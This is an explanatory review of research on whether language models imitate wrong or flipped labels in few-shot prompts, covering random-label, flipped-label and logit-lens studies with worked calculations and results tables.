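# Do language models imitate wrong answers in few-shot prompts? The evidence across tasks and model sizes

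## How wrong demonstrations are used to test a model

A large language model learns from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. People often give it a task by writing a few solved examples in the prompt, followed by their question. Each example, an input with its answer, is called a demonstration, and a prompt that contains demonstrations is called a few-shot prompt. The model answers by continuing the pattern, with no change to its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Researchers call this in-context learning. A question asked without demonstrations is called a zero-shot question.

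Demonstrations are sometimes wrong. *Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, 2023) gives the example of an inexperienced programmer who shows a code-writing model poor code and is then more likely to get poor code back. Some models repeat such errors even on questions they would otherwise get right. Researchers disagree about how general this weakness is.

Researchers also put wrong answers into prompts on purpose, because correct ones don't show whether a model is using the demonstrations. If a model calls a film review positive after four correctly labelled reviews, it may have learned something from them, or it may be relying on its training, which would lead to the same answer. When the labels are wrong, following them should lead to a different answer than relying on training.

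### One prompt in four versions

The usual test is sentiment classification, in which the model reads a snippet of a film review and answers Positive or Negative. The snippets in the table come from sample prompts in *Calibrate Before Use* by Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) and in the work of Halawi and colleagues. The last row is the question the model has to answer.

| Review | No demonstrations | Correct labels | Random labels | Flipped labels |
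|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subpar acting. | (absent) | Negative | Negative | Positive |
| Beautiful film. | (absent) | Positive | Negative | Negative |
| Well-rounded tribute. | (absent) | Positive | Positive | Negative |
| Skip this dreck. | (absent) | Negative | Positive | Positive |
| Amazing. | ? | ? | ? | ? |

The prompt without demonstrations measures the prior, the answer that the model favours from its training alone. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) lists four things that demonstrations with correct labels add: the format (an input, then its label), the kind of text to expect, the set of possible labels, and the pairing of each input with its own label. Random labels keep the first three and break only the pairing. The labels are drawn at random, so with two classes about half are still correct. The drop in performance from correct to random labels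 measures how much the pairing helped.

Flipped labels replace each correct label with its opposite, so the pattern is as regular as the original. A learner with no prior would find the two patterns equally easy to learn, so any difference in difficulty must come from what the model learned in training. Flipped labels are a harsher test than random labels because they provide evidence against the model's prior, whereas random labels only remove evidence.

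A companion test uses semantically unrelated labels, words with no meaning for the task. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) relabelled negative reviews "foo" and positive ones "bar", so that the models could learn the pairing only from the prompt. The test helps distinguish two reasons why a model might keep its old answers under flipped labels. It may be relying on its training more than the prompt, or it may be unable to learn any pairing from a prompt.

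Studies differ in what they mean by "all wrong" labels. With two classes, each example has only one possible wrong label, and Wei and colleagues point out that flipping a random half of the labels is equivalent to assigning them at random. With more classes, Min and colleagues draw each wrong label at random from the remaining ones, so no class has a single wrong answer for a model to copy. Halawi and colleagues instead apply one consistent permutation to all the classes, so every sports article in a prompt might be labeled Business. Of these two methods, only the permutation can show a model following a wrong rule.

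The labels also need to stay balanced. In *In-Context Fixation*, Liu (2026) gave six models of 0.8 to 8 billion parameters eight demonstrations all labeled "cat", then tested them on descriptions of dogs. Accuracy fell to 12% or less in every model. The largest, Qwen3-8B, scored 0%, compared with 42% when one of the eight labels was "dog". The models were reacting to which labels appeared in the prompt, which can happen without any wrong rule to follow. Flipping the labels of an unbalanced set mixes the two effects, because six positive and two negative demonstrations become two positive and six negative, which changes the balance as well as the rule. Short prompts with random labels can have the same problem, since with four demonstrations and two classes, one draw in eight gives every demonstration the same label.

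### Ignoring, confusion and copying

A model can respond to flipped labels in three ways: it can ignore them and answer as before, guess, or copy the demonstrated rule by giving the wrong answer it dictates.

Suppose a model classifies 100 reviews, half of them positive, and gets 80 right after correct demonstrations. If it ignores the flipped labels, it still scores 80%. If it guesses, it scores about 50%. If it copies the flip perfectly, it reverses every answer, so its 80 right answers become wrong, its 20 wrong answers become right, and it scores 20%. It would score 0% only if it had made no mistakes after correct demonstrations. Wei and colleagues use the same example of 80% and 20% to explain their results.

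Scores in the middle of the scale are hard to interpret. Suppose the model copies the flipped labels on half of 100 reviews and ignores the flip on the other half. It gets 10 right where it copies and 40 right where it ignores the flip, so it scores 50%, the same as a model that guesses throughout. A score of 60% fits both a model that copies on a third of the reviews and one that guesses on two thirds. Wei and colleagues read any score above 50% as a sign that the model cannot override its prior, which seems too strong, because the model may be overriding its prior on many reviews. A score well below 50% is easier to interpret. The model must be copying on some reviews, because guessing does not reliably produce scores below chance.

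This ambiguity turns up in practice. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a mid-sized open model, on SST-2, a standard collection of film-review snippets. It scored 90.4% zero-shot, 92.5% after eight correct demonstrations and 47.4% after eight flipped ones. In the flipped condition 52.6% of its answers agreed with the flip, but that adds nothing, since with two classes the figures have to sum to 100. The model may have guessed nearly everywhere or copied on slightly more than half the reviews. (The same paper makes much of a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero, the share of answers that match both the true label and the flipped one. No answer can match both, so the rate is zero by definition and is no evidence about the model.)

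Tasks with three or more classes help distinguish imitation from ordinary error, because a wrong answer can be either the label that follows from the demonstrations or a different one. The next table shows the calculation for the 80% model, assuming its ordinary errors are split evenly between the two wrong labels.

| Response to flipped labels | Two classes: right | Three classes: right | Three classes: the demonstrated wrong label | Three classes: the other wrong label |
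|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the flip | 80% | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Guesses | 50% | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Copies on every item | 20% | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| Copies on half, ignores on half | 50% | 45% | 45% | 10% |

Guessing and half-copying give identical results with two classes, but here they differ by more than 20 points in the last column. Krishna Kumar ran the same Llama model on MNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. After flipped demonstrations, 58.9% of answers were right, 27.0% followed the flip and 14.1% gave the third label. Most of the errors followed the flip, so at least some of them look like copying. On news topics, which have four classes, 43.9% of answers were right, 20.8% followed the flip and 35.3% went to the other two labels, nearly 18% each. Those two labels alone account for more errors than the model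 made in total with correct demonstrations (14.4%), so much of the damage on this task was confusion.

When a test permutes the labels in the demonstrations, a model's ordinary errors can look like copying. This happens if the model often mistakes one class for another and the permutation maps the first class to the second. Halawi and colleagues reduce the problem by choosing a new permutation for each prompt. They then divide the rate at which the model picks the permuted label by the rate expected from guessing, so a score of 1 means chance regardless of the number of classes.

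Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, had models infer a hidden arithmetic operation from worked examples and corrupted one of them, for instance by multiplying where all the others added. Because the answers were open-ended, a wrong number often showed which operation the model had used. Among the answers that went from right to wrong, 81% in Qwen3-4B and 71% in Llama-3.2-3B matched the corrupted operation. The models did no better than chance without demonstrations, so this experiment tests conflict among demonstrations rather than conflict with the models' prior knowledge.

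### Three measures

The accuracy gap is accuracy with correct demonstrations minus accuracy with wrong ones, everything else held equal. For the 80% model, it is 0 points if the model ignores the flip, 30 if it guesses and 60 if it copies the flipped labels. The comparison with correct demonstrations matters because comparing with zero-shot accuracy can make wrong demonstrations look helpful. On QQP, a set of question pairs where the task is to spot duplicates, Krishna Kumar's Llama model scored 40.6% zero-shot, 78.4% after correct demonstrations and 71.6% after flipped ones. Flipping the labels lowered accuracy by about 7 points, but the model still scored 31 points above zero-shot, presumably because both kinds of demonstration provide things like the format and label set.

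The gap also depends on how accurate the model is after correct demonstrations. If two models both copy the wrong answer on half of all items in a two-class task, both score 50% after wrong demonstrations. A model that scored 60% after correct demonstrations then has a gap of 10 points, while one that scored 90% has a gap of 40, although they copy equally often. If a model barely beats guessing after correct demonstrations, a small gap is not evidence that it is robust.

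Accuracy figures from different papers can't always be compared directly, because the papers score answers against different labels. Wei and colleagues and Halawi and colleagues use the true labels, so a model that copies the wrong demonstrations gets a low score. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, use the flipped labels, so the same model gets a high score. With two classes, 20% under one method is equivalent to 80% under the other.

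Calibrated accuracy corrects for a model's bias towards one label. Zhao and colleagues traced such biases in GPT-3 to labels that are frequent in the prompt, labels near its end, and words common in the training text. To measure the bias, they replaced the review to be classified with the string "N/A", which has no sentiment. After one negative and one positive demonstration, the model still gave Positive a probability of 61.8%. Their correction divides each label's probability for a review by that label's probability for "N/A". A review rated 58% Positive and 42% Negative then scores 0.94 for Positive (58 divided by 61.8) and 1.10 for Negative (42 divided by 38.2), so the answer changes to Negative. With another of their prompts, moving the cut-off for Positive from 50% to 68% raised accuracy to 94%.

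Halawi and colleagues use a simpler calibration method for two balanced classes. They count an answer as right if the true label gets a higher probability than its own median across the dataset. Without calibration, a bias toward one label can look like an inability to tell the classes apart. A model that answers "Positive" to every review scores 50% on a balanced set, even if it consistently gives "Positive" a higher probability for favorable reviews than for unfavorable ones. Liu found that a 40-point loss remained even after calibration when all the demonstrations had the same label.

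Log likelihood is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label, averaged over the test items; closer to zero is better. It can change when accuracy does not, because accuracy depends only on which label the model rates most probable. Suppose a model gives the correct label a probability of 95% when the labels in the prompt are correct and 60% when some are wrong. It is right both times, but its log likelihood falls from −0.05 to −0.51. An even guess between two labels would score −0.69. When Kossen and colleagues gave four Falcon models randomly labelled film reviews, all four had worse log likelihood than with correct labels, but only one lost much accuracy. Such a fall shows that the labels affected the model, but not that the model imitated them, since becoming less certain is a sensible response to noisy examples.

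### What "general" can mean

To call the weakness general is to make up to three claims, and each could be true without the others.

One claim is that wrong demonstrations hurt performance on many kinds of question, not only on film reviews. An average over datasets cannot settle this, because a large loss on one task can hide the lack of any loss on another. Most of the tests also use classification or multiple choice, where wrong labels are easy to make. Open-ended answers have no obvious opposite, and Min and colleagues explain that it is hard to break the link between question and answer in these tasks without also changing what the answers look like.

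Another claim is that the tendency to imitate wrong answers persists, or even grows, as models get larger. The cleanest test compares models that differ only in size. Wei and colleagues used Google's PaLM models, which have 8, 62 and 540 billion weights and were trained on the same data. Since larger models usually start from higher accuracy, the gap between their accuracy with correct and wrong demonstrations can widen even if they copy wrong answers no more often than smaller models.

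Some tests compare models that were trained in different ways. A base model is trained only to predict text. Instruction tuning trains it further on instructions paired with good responses, and a reasoning model is trained to write out a long series of intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Either kind of further training might make a model less likely to follow wrong demonstrations, or more likely. A fair test compares a tuned model with the base model it came from. Wei and colleagues compared PaLM with its tuned version for this reason, and declined to compare OpenAI's GPT-3 with InstructGPT because they could not tell whether tuning was the only difference.

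### Three views

Min and colleagues first reported that giving demonstrations random labels only slightly reduces models' accuracy. In their view, wrong labels barely matter because demonstrations show the model the format, the kind of text and the possible answers, and the model relies on its training to match inputs to answers.

A second view is that models copy the wrong answers they see, picking up the false rule from the prompt and applying it to questions they could have answered correctly. Halawi and colleagues drew this conclusion from flipped-label experiments on 14 datasets.

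Kossen and colleagues argue that models learn from the labels in the prompt but are still influenced by their training. When the labels in the demonstrations are flipped, the models' answers shift towards the flipped labels, but adding more demonstrations does not remove the influence of training.

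## The view that wrong labels barely matter

In 2022 Min and colleagues reported that few-shot prompts work almost as well with random labels as with correct ones. The result surprised many researchers, who had assumed that a model learns a task from the pairs in its prompt much as an ordinary classifier learns from its training data, and others soon challenged it. The models on both sides of the dispute, from GPT-2 to Llama 2, came out between 2019 and 2023, and their scores are a poor guide to current models. The dispute still helps show which features of a test make wrong labels look harmless.

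### The random-label experiment

Min and colleagues used six language models: GPT-2 Large and a variant of it called MetaICL (774 million parameters each), GPT-J (6 billion), two fairseq models (6.7 and 13 billion) and the base version of GPT-3 (175 billion). They ran each model in two ways, which makes 12 set-ups. In the direct method, the usual one, the model is given a review and assigns a probability to each label as the next word. In the channel method, the model is given each label in turn and assigns a probability to the review, and the label that makes the review most probable becomes the answer.

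The experiments used 26 datasets, 16 for classification and 10 for multiple choice, and each prompt contained 16 demonstrations from one dataset. GPT-3 and the larger fairseq model were tested on only six datasets because of cost. Replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered scores by 0 to 5 points in nearly every set-up. The average loss was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. The classification scores are macro-F1, which averages a model's scores on each class, so a model can't score well by always choosing the most common class.

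The result held when Min and colleagues varied the experiment. With different numbers of demonstrations, random labels usually lowered performance by 0.8 to 1.6 points, though the drop was 4.4 points in classification with only four demonstrations. Hand-written prompt templates gave similar results to minimal ones. The drop was smaller when the random labels followed the true class frequencies instead of being equally likely, falling from 5.0 to 3.5 points for GPT-J with the channel method.

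If the pairs in the prompt were mostly noise, the models must have learned in training to associate favourable reviews with the word "positive". Min and colleagues conclude that demonstrations mainly help a model use an ability it already has. They write that if learning means picking up the link between inputs and labels, their findings suggest that language models do not learn new tasks from a prompt. They also point out that someone with unlabelled texts and a list of possible labels could pair them at random and get nearly the full benefit of a few-shot prompt.

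In a reply to reviewers, they said they expected the finding to hold only where the model's training had already included the link between inputs and labels.

### What demonstrations supply instead

To find out where the benefit came from, Min and colleagues removed other parts of the demonstrations, using GPT-J and MetaICL on nine of the datasets. When they replaced the inputs with unrelated sentences from a news collection, scores fell by another 3 to 16 points in three of the four set-ups. Their explanation is that text of the expected kind makes the task more like the text prediction the model was trained on.

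They then kept the inputs and used random English words as labels, so that a sentence from a financial report might be labeled "unanimity" or "wave". With the direct method, performance was 5 to 16 points lower than with random labels from the real set. With the channel method, it was at most 2 points lower, presumably because a channel model never has to produce a label.

The format also mattered. Prompts that listed only inputs or only labels did about as well as prompts with no demonstrations, or worse. Pairing inputs with labels preserved much of the benefit even when the labels were meaningless. For example, GPT-J with the channel method kept 87% of its gain in classification when every label was a random English word.

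Later work supports this part of the view. Liu reports reproducing the random-label result on newer base models. Liu also labelled demonstrations with a mix of five nonsense words (foo, bar, vex, nit and orb). Four models put 42% to 67% of their probability on those five words and less than 0.2% on "dog", the correct answer. The label set in a prompt can evidently restrict a model's answers even when the labels are nonsense.

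*When Demonstrations Fail* (2026) reports that two models that take audio as input, Qwen2.5-Omni and Phi-4-Multimodal, kept to the demonstrated answer format just as reliably after the experimenters shuffled the labels among the audio clips. The models could therefore learn the format from mismatched pairs. Their emotion recognition also held up, but their speech transcription became noticeably worse.

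### When every label is wrong

Because random labels are sometimes correct, Min and colleagues also varied the share of correct labels from 100% down to zero, again with GPT-J and MetaICL on nine datasets. When every label in the prompt was wrong, GPT-J kept 97% of the improvement from demonstrations in multiple choice, while MetaICL kept 92% in classification and 100% in multiple choice. However, MetaICL's developers had trained it further on tasks laid out as few-shot prompts, which seems to have weakened its use of labels.

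GPT-J did worse in classification, losing nearly 10 points when all the labels were wrong, though it still beat its zero-shot score. Three of the five datasets in this test have two classes, so some of the loss could reflect copying, but an average over all five can't distinguish copying from confusion.

*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) describes a similar asymmetry in Mamba2 and Zamba2, two models with just over a billion parameters each. Both rely wholly or partly on an alternative to the transformer, the standard design for language models. Correct demonstrations helped them only marginally, but entirely wrong ones hurt them a great deal. A small benefit from correct labels therefore doesn't mean that wrong labels do little harm.

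### Label noise in small transformers

*Exploring the Robustness of In-Context Learning with Noisy Labels* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2024) supports this view with evidence from small transformers trained from scratch on arithmetic instead of text. Each demonstration paired a list of 20 numbers with an answer, computed by multiplying each number by a hidden weight and adding the results. The weights differed between prompts, so the model had to infer them from the demonstrations. The researchers then added noise to the answers in the prompt and compared the model's prediction with the noise-free answer.

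With four common types of noise, the transformer did better than the simpler statistical methods it was compared with. It performed about as well as it did without noise until the noise reached an estimated standard deviation of 0.45 for bell-shaped (Gaussian) noise and 1.10 for uniform noise. Two other types hurt performance at about half the Gaussian level: noise that grows with the size of the answer, and noise that adds one of two fixed values to some answers and leaves the rest unchanged. The transformer could do worse on these than a method that always answers zero. Models trained on noisy answers later handled heavy noise better.

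The noise is small compared with the spread of the answers. Each answer is a sum of 20 products, each with a variance of 1, so the answers have a standard deviation of √20, or about 4.5. Gaussian noise of 0.45 therefore shifts a typical answer by about a tenth of that standard deviation. A random label in a two-class task is a much bigger disturbance, since it is wrong half of the time.

The experiment also supports a different conclusion from the one Min and colleagues drew. These transformers had no information about the hidden weights before reading the prompt, so a model that ignored the answers could do no better than predict zero. They tolerated noise by combining many slightly wrong answers into a good estimate, so they were using the labels. The findings are only loosely connected to the random-label result, though Cheng and colleagues present them as consistent with it. They show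 that a transformer can cope with moderate errors in its demonstrations, but they can't show whether a language model, which has a prior about film reviews, needs the labels at all.

### Measuring the effect dataset by dataset

Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022) published the most direct challenge within months, in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*. They objected to the averaging across datasets and repeated the experiment with GPT-J and the larger GPT-NeoX (20 billion parameters) on 17 classification datasets, most of them from the original study. They again used 16 demonstrations per prompt, but relied mainly on the direct method and plain accuracy. They also introduced two measures.

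Label-correctness sensitivity is the slope of a straight line fitted to accuracy as the share of correct labels changes:

accuracy = β₀ + β₁ × (percentage of demonstrations with correct labels)

The slope β₁ is the sensitivity. A value of 0.3 means that accuracy falls by 0.3 percentage points for each additional 1% of the labels that are wrong, or by 30 points when all the labels are wrong instead of all correct.

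The ground-truth label effect ratio compares the benefit of correct labels with the benefit of having demonstrations at all:

ratio = (accuracy with correct labels − accuracy with random labels) ÷ (accuracy with correct labels − zero-shot accuracy)

A ratio of 0 means random labels work as well as correct ones, and a ratio of 1 means the whole benefit disappears without correct labels. Yoo and colleagues cut off values outside this range.

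In TREC, for example, questions must be classified by the type of answer they need. GPT-NeoX scored 34.8, 41.2, 43.9, 56.8 and 67.4% on it with 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100% correct labels. A straight line through these points has a slope of 0.32. The model scored 42.6% with random labels and 21.2% zero-shot, so the ratio is (67.4 − 42.6) ÷ (67.4 − 21.2) = 0.54. Slightly more than half of the benefit of the examples therefore depended on correct labels.

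Sensitivity averaged 0.309 over all 17 datasets but ranged from slightly below zero to 0.815. The next table gives some of the accuracies behind these figures, in percent, and the ratio calculated from them.

| Dataset and model | Zero-shot | Correct labels | Random labels | All wrong | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews), GPT-NeoX | 74.5 | 88.3 | 84.9 | 70.7 | 0.24 |
| SST-2 (film reviews), GPT-J | 75.5 | 90.3 | 53.6 | 49.4 | 1 |
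| TREC (question types), GPT-NeoX | 21.2 | 67.4 | 42.6 | 34.8 | 0.54 |
| Financial Phrasebank (tone of financial news), GPT-NeoX | 21.9 | 80.2 | 33.6 | 25.0 | 0.80 |
| RTE (does one sentence follow from another?), GPT-NeoX | 52.7 | 57.0 | 55.9 | 54.8 | 0.27 |
| MRPC (do two sentences mean the same?), GPT-NeoX | 68.4 | 53.6 | 35.6 | 31.9 | 0 |
| Hate speech, GPT-NeoX | 89.5 | 85.0 | 71.3 | 13.2 | 0 |

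On the same film reviews, random labels lowered GPT-NeoX's score by 3 points and GPT-J's by 37. GPT-J fell far below its zero-shot score, which contradicts the idea that demonstrations help whatever their labels. The ratio doesn't show this because it is capped at 1, and the uncapped value is about 2.5. The ratio also fails when correct demonstrations do worse than none. On MRPC, random labels lowered the score by 18 points, but the ratio is 0 because its denominator is negative.

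The largest drops need a different explanation. Accuracy on hate speech fell by 72 points when the labels went from all correct to all wrong, but roughly nine in ten test items in this dataset belong to one class. GPT-NeoX's macro-F1 after correct demonstrations was 47.3, almost exactly what a model would get by always giving the majority answer. The model had apparently not learned to recognise hate speech from the correct labels, so the drop was not a loss of that ability. Wrong labels made the majority class less common in the prompt, and the model then gave that answer less often.

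Yoo and colleagues noticed the problem and repeated the test on the unbalanced datasets with balanced demonstrations. Sensitivity fell but remained substantial, at 0.189 for GPT-NeoX and 0.308 for GPT-J. Some of the disagreement between the two groups also comes from their choice of score. Across all the datasets, random labels lowered GPT-NeoX's accuracy by an average of roughly 15 points, but lowered its macro-F1, the score Min and colleagues had used for classification, by only 8 or 9. Even that smaller loss is about three times the earlier average.

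Both measures also fell as the prompt template became more detailed, while accuracy held steady. A minimal template contains only the review and its label, while a more verbose one adds the question "Is the following review positive or negative?" before each review. The measures presumably fell because the labels add less information when the prompt already spells out the task. Sensitivity also fell with the channel method and with the calibration method of Zhao and colleagues, and it rose with the number of demonstrations.

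Yoo and colleagues also replaced the labels with letters, numbers or random words, using one symbol for each class. Models did better with these prompts than with prompts that had real labels in random order. Since the symbols carried little or no meaning for the task, the models must have learned something from how inputs and labels were paired.

### Random labels in longer prompts

Kossen and colleagues repeated the random-label experiment on nine tasks with ten models from the Llama, Llama 2 and Falcon families, using 500 random sets of demonstrations for each pair of model and task. They filled the prompt to its limit, which allowed between 13 and 140 demonstrations depending on the model and task. They could also track performance at every shorter length without extra computation, because a language model predicts every word of its prompt from the words before it. Its predictions at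 the label positions show how it would have answered after one demonstration, after two, and so on.

They drew the random labels from each task's own training set, so common classes stayed common. This is the milder kind of randomness that had reduced the loss in the original study. The next table shows how much four of the models lost at full length. Each cell gives the loss in log likelihood, then the loss in accuracy in points. A negative number means the model did better with random labels.

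| Task | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 70B | Falcon 7B | Falcon 40B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 0.42 / 28.4 | 0.51 / 34.8 | 0.20 / 6.8 | 0.34 / 20.2 |
| Subjective or objective sentences | 0.39 / 39.8 | 0.53 / 29.8 | 0.19 / 14.4 | 0.35 / 22.2 |
| Financial Phrasebank | 0.57 / 30.4 | 0.57 / 27.0 | 0.25 / 24.0 | 0.31 / 10.0 |
| Hate speech | 0.18 / 16.2 | 0.34 / 28.6 | 0.06 / 7.6 | 0.18 / 10.6 |
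| News topics (AG News) | 0.53 / 13.4 | 0.80 / 24.4 | 0.31 / 13.2 | 0.90 / 49.4 |
| Medical question pairs | 0.03 / 3.8 | 0.29 / 19.6 | 0.01 / 3.0 | 0.06 / 11.2 |
| MRPC | 0.02 / 5.2 | 0.04 / 3.6 | 0.01 / 2.6 | 0.01 / −0.4 |
| RTE | 0.03 / 4.0 | 0.22 / 14.0 | −0.01 / −1.4 | 0.01 / 0.4 |
| WNLI (sentence pairs that turn on a pronoun) | 0.02 / 3.0 | 0.18 / 13.6 | 0.01 / 0.0 | 0.02 / 1.2 |

A log-likelihood loss of 0.51 means that the probability of the correct label fell, on a geometric average, to about 60% of its earlier value. Llama 2 70B's losses were statistically significant on all nine tasks, and its accuracy fell by about 22 points on average. The other three models lost little on the tasks in the bottom four rows, which require comparing two sentences. Most of the models struggled to beat guessing on these tasks even with correct labels, and Kossen and colleagues excluded the cases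 where a model did no better than guessing.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) compared two sets of labels with the same number of errors, using Llama base models and many demonstrations. A language model produced one set, and the experimenters made the other by corrupting labels at random. The model-made labels always led to substantially better results. If base models were robust to label noise, the two sets should have worked about equally well. The researchers suspect that the model-made labels fit the model's own understanding of the task better, which would mean that the damage depends on which labels are wrong as well as how many.

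### Why the first study saw so little

Kossen and colleagues suggest four reasons why the original study found such small losses, and the published results make it possible to check them.

They point out that Min and colleagues did not look at probabilities, which can worsen while accuracy barely changes, as happened with most of the Falcon models on film reviews. But this cannot be the main reason Min and colleagues found so little effect, because Llama 2 7B lost 28 points of ordinary accuracy on the same reviews, and Yoo and colleagues found large losses using accuracy alone.

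They also argue that 16 demonstrations are too few, because the damage grows as the prompt gets longer. It does grow, but it can be large even when the prompt is short. GPT-J lost 37 points on film reviews with 16 demonstrations, and Falcon 40B lost 49 points on news topics with 25.

They also cite model size, since GPT-3 was the only model in the original study with more than 20 billion parameters. Size may affect label sensitivity in general, but a large loss doesn't require a large model, since GPT-J, which Min and colleagues also tested, has only 6 billion parameters.

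The remaining reason, which has the best support, is that some of the original scores may have been close to guessing, so wrong labels could not lower them much. Min and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that, with the direct method, GPT-2, GPT-J and the smaller fairseq model did not significantly beat guessing on many of the classification datasets. Across their 17 datasets, Yoo and colleagues found that where sensitivity was below 0.1, the model could barely do the task even with correct labels. The sentence-pair tasks in the table above also fit this explanation, since Llama 2 70B was better at them than the smaller models and its scores fell more on most of them.

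Two further differences between the studies probably mattered at least as much. One is the channel method, which the original study used in half of its set-ups and for all the classification results in its test with varying shares of correct labels. With GPT-J and the channel method, Min and colleagues measured a loss of nearly 14 points of macro-F1 on Financial Phrasebank, their largest on any dataset. Yoo and colleagues used the direct method with the same model and dataset and measured a loss of 36 points, though their prompts also differed in small ways, so the method may not explain the whole difference. Much of the original classification evidence therefore came either from direct models that scored near chance or from channel models, which depend less on the labels.

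The other difference is the choice of datasets. The original study's 26 datasets did not include SST-2, TREC or AG News, where models could do well after correct demonstrations and random labels could greatly reduce accuracy. An average over tasks that were hard for the models was bound to make labels look less important.

### What survives of the view

The account of what demonstrations provide besides correct labels has held up well, and demonstrations can help even when their labels are random. On TREC, GPT-NeoX scored twice as high with randomly labelled demonstrations as it did zero-shot. Kossen and colleagues, who reject the claim that labels barely matter, also found that log likelihood improved in some cases despite random labels. They agree that the models were recognising a task they had already learned.

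The claim that wrong labels barely matter holds only in a narrower form. Random labels do little harm when a model can't do the task anyway, or when the prompt specifies the task in some other way. They may also do little harm in multiple-choice questions about facts. Knowing what blocks sunshine doesn't help a model answer what creates a valley, so wrong answers have less of a pattern to disrupt. Kossen and colleagues consider this plausible for question answering, but add that a capable model might detect that the answers in the prompt are random and imitate the randomness.

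The general claim that wrong labels barely matter is false for classification tasks that a model can do. The Llama models commonly lost 10 to 40 points, and the small average losses reported in 2022 came largely from tests in which the labels could have little effect. Later work has settled on a mixed description. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (2026), which covers the use of language models to label text, summarises earlier findings that random labels sometimes have limited effects, but that models can also learn new input-label pairings from a prompt and lose accuracy when the pairs are corrupted.

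Random labels contain no wrong rule to follow, so these results don't show that the models were copying. For the same reason, a model that loses no accuracy with random labels might still follow a prompt in which every label is wrong in the same way.

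## The view that models copy the wrong answers they are shown

Halawi and colleagues flipped the labels in few-shot prompts to test whether models follow a wrong rule in the prompt. They then searched the models for the parts that spread the error. Later work extends their result to arithmetic, prompts with a single wrong demonstration, and non-transformer models.

### Flipped labels on 14 datasets

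The 14 datasets cover sentiment, hate speech, stance, paraphrases, inference between sentences, and topics. Eight of the 11 models are base models with 410 million to 20 billion parameters: GPT-2 XL, GPT-J, GPT-NeoX, Llama 2 7B and four sizes of Pythia. The other three are instruction-tuned versions of GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX. Halawi and colleagues wrote 1,000 prompts for each model and dataset, each with fresh demonstrations. A prompt held up to 40 demonstrations, or 20 for GPT-2 XL, which has a shorter context window. The researchers drew the classes with equal probability, so flipping the labels did not change the balance of labels much.

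With 40 demonstrations, GPT-J averaged 65.5% accuracy when the labels were correct and 37.4% when they were flipped, a gap of 28 points. The gap was 12 points for GPT-2 XL and 16 for GPT-NeoX. On most datasets, the gap grew as the prompt got longer.

Milder errors reduced accuracy less. GPT-J's gap was 15 points with random labels and 12 points when half of the demonstrations were labeled correctly and half had flipped labels. Halawi and colleagues also tried prompts with 20, 40, 60 and 80% wrong labels, and accuracy changed smoothly between the all-correct and all-wrong results. There seems to be no threshold at which models suddenly switch to the wrong rule.

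### Copying or confusion

GPT-J's 37.4% is roughly what guessing would score on average, about 37%, since six of the datasets have two classes and the others have more. The score therefore doesn't show that GPT-J copied the flipped labels, which may only have made it guess.

To tell the two apart, Halawi and colleagues measured copying on the nine tasks with more than two classes. They used their permuted score, on which 1 means chance. GPT-J's average score rose steadily with the number of flipped demonstrations and had doubled after 40.

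The doubling does not by itself show copying, because confusion could also produce it. Suppose a model gets 62.5% of a four-class task right without demonstrations and spreads its errors evenly, so that each wrong label receives 12.5% of its answers. Guessing would give each label 25%, so the model's permuted score is 12.5/25, or 0.5. If flipped demonstrations then reduce the model to guessing, the score doubles to 1 without any copying. Stronger evidence is that GPT-J came to choose the permuted label more often than the other labels. Guessing would not favour that label, particularly since the permutation changed from prompt to prompt. Confusion may still have contributed, but the model was clearly copying on a good share of the questions.

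### Reading predictions off the middle layers

Models like GPT-J often answer these questions correctly without demonstrations. Halawi and colleagues conjectured that when the model gives a wrong answer, the right one is still present somewhere inside it, and they looked for the point where the right and wrong answers diverge.

A transformer processes text in a stack of layers, 28 of them in GPT-J. For each word (strictly, each token, which may be part of a word) it keeps a long list of numbers called the hidden state, and every layer adds something to it. After the last layer, a fixed matrix converts the hidden state into a score for every word that could come next. The logit lens, a method that the blogger nostalgebraist published in 2020, applies this last step early:

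scores after layer ℓ = W × LayerNorm(h_ℓ)

Here h_ℓ is the hidden state of the prompt's last word after ℓ layers, LayerNorm is the rescaling the model normally applies at the end, and W is the final matrix. The result is the prediction the model would make if it stopped at layer ℓ.

A common alternative to the logit lens is to train a small classifier, called a probe, on the hidden states. Halawi and colleagues point out that a probe can often find the right answer even if the model does not use it. The logit lens needs no training and finds an answer only if the hidden states already encode it in the form the model uses for output.

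In the early layers, accuracy was about the same whether the labels in the prompt were correct or flipped. The two accuracies then diverged sharply at what Halawi and colleagues call the critical layer, where the gap first reaches half its final size. This layer fell between layers 13 and 14 in GPT-J on all but two datasets, at layer 9 in Pythia 6.9B, and between layers 13 and 17 in Llama 2 7B. After it, accuracy tended to keep rising with correct labels and to fall with flipped ones.

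Halawi and colleagues call this decline overthinking, a term from earlier research on networks whose early predictions were more accurate than their final ones. With flipped demonstrations, GPT-J did better on all but one dataset if it stopped after 16 layers. Llama 2 7B did better on all 14 datasets if it stopped after 19.

The effect is less consistent in other models. Three of the four Pythia models improved on only 11 of 16 datasets (including two toy tasks among the 16), which is not far from chance. The stopping point also varied widely between models, from layer 5 in one Pythia model to layer 16 in a larger one, and choosing it after seeing the results would make the method look better than it is. Prompt wording also mattered. Of 15 templates for film reviews, ten showed accuracy rising and then falling after flipped labels, four did not, and one gave poor results whatever the labels.

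Overthinking also occurs with correct demonstrations. Halawi and colleagues were surprised to find that stopping at the critical layer improved accuracy on most datasets even when every label was correct. Part of the benefit of stopping early may therefore be unrelated to imitation.

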